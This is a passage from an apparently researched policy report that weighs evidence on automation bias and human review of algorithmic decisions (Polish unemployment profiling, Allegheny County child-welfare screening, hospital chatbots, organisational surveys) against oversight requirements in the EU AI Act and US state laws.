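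Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that experts are affected as well as novices. The studies they reviewed came mostly from aviation and similar control tasks. Their findings support limiting an overseer's other tasks, but they don't establish a maximum caseload for recruiters.

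The evidence is better for having people think before they see the system's answer, or at least before they accept it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from AI. Under three different designs, participants had to decide for themselves first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an employer that asks its staff which design they prefer may choose a less effective one. However, the task was much less serious than hiring.

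A second reviewer may catch fewer additional errors than expected. In Skitka and colleagues' flight experiment, pairs followed wrong instructions and missed problems as often as people working alone. The members of each pair worked together, so one could rely on the other. Separate checks, which the AI Act requires for biometric matches, should reduce that risk, but the experiment does not show by how much.

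### How often people override systems in real use

Experiments can exaggerate or understate what happens at work, where people know their cases and have managers to satisfy. The simplest workplace measure is how often overseers depart from the system's output.

In 2014 Poland began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Employment office staff could change the profile. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in 0.58% of cases. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

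That figure may reflect rubber-stamping, but a low override rate alone cannot prove it, because staff also have few reasons to intervene when the software is good. Suppose staff change 58 of every 10,000 profiles, and every change is correct. The table shows how the share of errors they catch depends on how many profiles were wrong to begin with, which the override rate does not measure.

| Profiles that were wrong | Profiles staff corrected | Share of errors caught |
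|---|---|---|
| 60 | 58 | 97% |
| 500 | 58 | 12% |
| 2,000 | 58 | 3% |

If some of the 58 changes were themselves mistakes, the true shares would be lower. Only rechecking the profiles that staff left unchanged could distinguish these offices. Even without a recheck, a very low rate of changes is more suspicious if staff had no time to question a profile or expected trouble from their managers for doing so.

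In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores calls about possible child abuse or neglect, and call screeners decide whether to investigate. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that screeners had disagreed with the score about a third of the time.

This rate would not prove good oversight either, but here researchers could check whether staff disagreed in the right cases, because a technical fault had caused the tool to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This evaluation, which Green also cites, is probably the most favourable to human oversight. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, found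 a 9% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation, compared with the 20% gap the algorithm alone would have produced.

A smaller gap does not prove that each decision was right. But the screeners, unlike most participants in the experiments, had the caller's account and other information about the family that the score did not fully reflect.

Some evidence from hospitals also suggests that doctors do not automatically adopt what AI writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real care, compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the two sets of notes, and the doctors' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. But the comparison involved no known errors, so it cannot show whether these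 doctors would have caught one, and one would also expect similar notes if they had ignored the chatbot.

### What organisations say about their own checks

Survey results are much more positive. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the UK data protection regulator's draft impact assessment, cites government research on organisations that have adopted AI. Of these, 84% said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. According to the University of Washington, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said in one survey that they do not reject applicants without human review.

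These answers are useful evidence that most organisations have a person somewhere in the process, or think they should, but almost no evidence of what that person achieves. Uber could have given the same answers about the fraud reviews that the Amsterdam court later found symbolic.

The same problem affects estimates of how common automated decisions are. In 2024, only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data reported making them, rising to 10% among large businesses. The ICO notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" because a person is involved. If that involvement is often token, the real figure is higher. It would be more informative to ask organisations how many outputs their reviewers changed last year, and how many errors they found when they rechecked approved outputs. Many organisations presumably could not answer the second question.

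### The legal requirements compared with the evidence

| Requirement | Where it appears | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training or competence | EU AI Act, California, Colorado | Some benefit, but trained and very experienced doctors still followed wrong advice |
| Authority to override | EU AI Act, California, Colorado | Staff used it well in Allegheny County; professionals in Italy and Germany used it often but did not prevent discrimination |
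| Awareness of automation bias | EU AI Act | A general warning was not enough; one trial supports warnings about particular outputs |
| Information about the output | EU AI Act, California, Colorado | Mixed; one format made errors more likely |
| Considering the original evidence | California, Colorado | Not enough alone, since radiologists had the images and hiring participants had the CVs |
| Two people to confirm a match | EU AI Act | Pairs working together did no better in one older experiment, which did not test separate checks |
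| Logs, a stop function, a published contact | EU AI Act (logs and stop function), South Korea (contact) | None of these studies tests them |

Most of these findings show that a requirement is insufficient, not that it is useless. Almost every participant was free to reject the AI's advice, for example, so the experiments cannot show how much worse people would do without that freedom. None of the studies tests Colorado's review on request. A reviewer who knows that someone has complained may check the decision more carefully than one working through a list, or may be inclined to defend it.

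The more promising results come from features such as warnings about particular outputs and making people think before they see the answer, which the laws mostly leave to companies. These results support the case for more attention to how oversight is structured, but each needs repeating with recruiters, caseworkers and other real overseers before a legislature could sensibly make the feature compulsory.

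Overseers may also catch fewer errors in ordinary work than in the experiments, where errors were frequent. Three in ten of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong, as were half of the suggestions in the Pakistani trial's error group. In the invented hiring example, only one rejection in 20 is wrong, so the recruiter has less reason to look closely, and she will have even less as the software improves.
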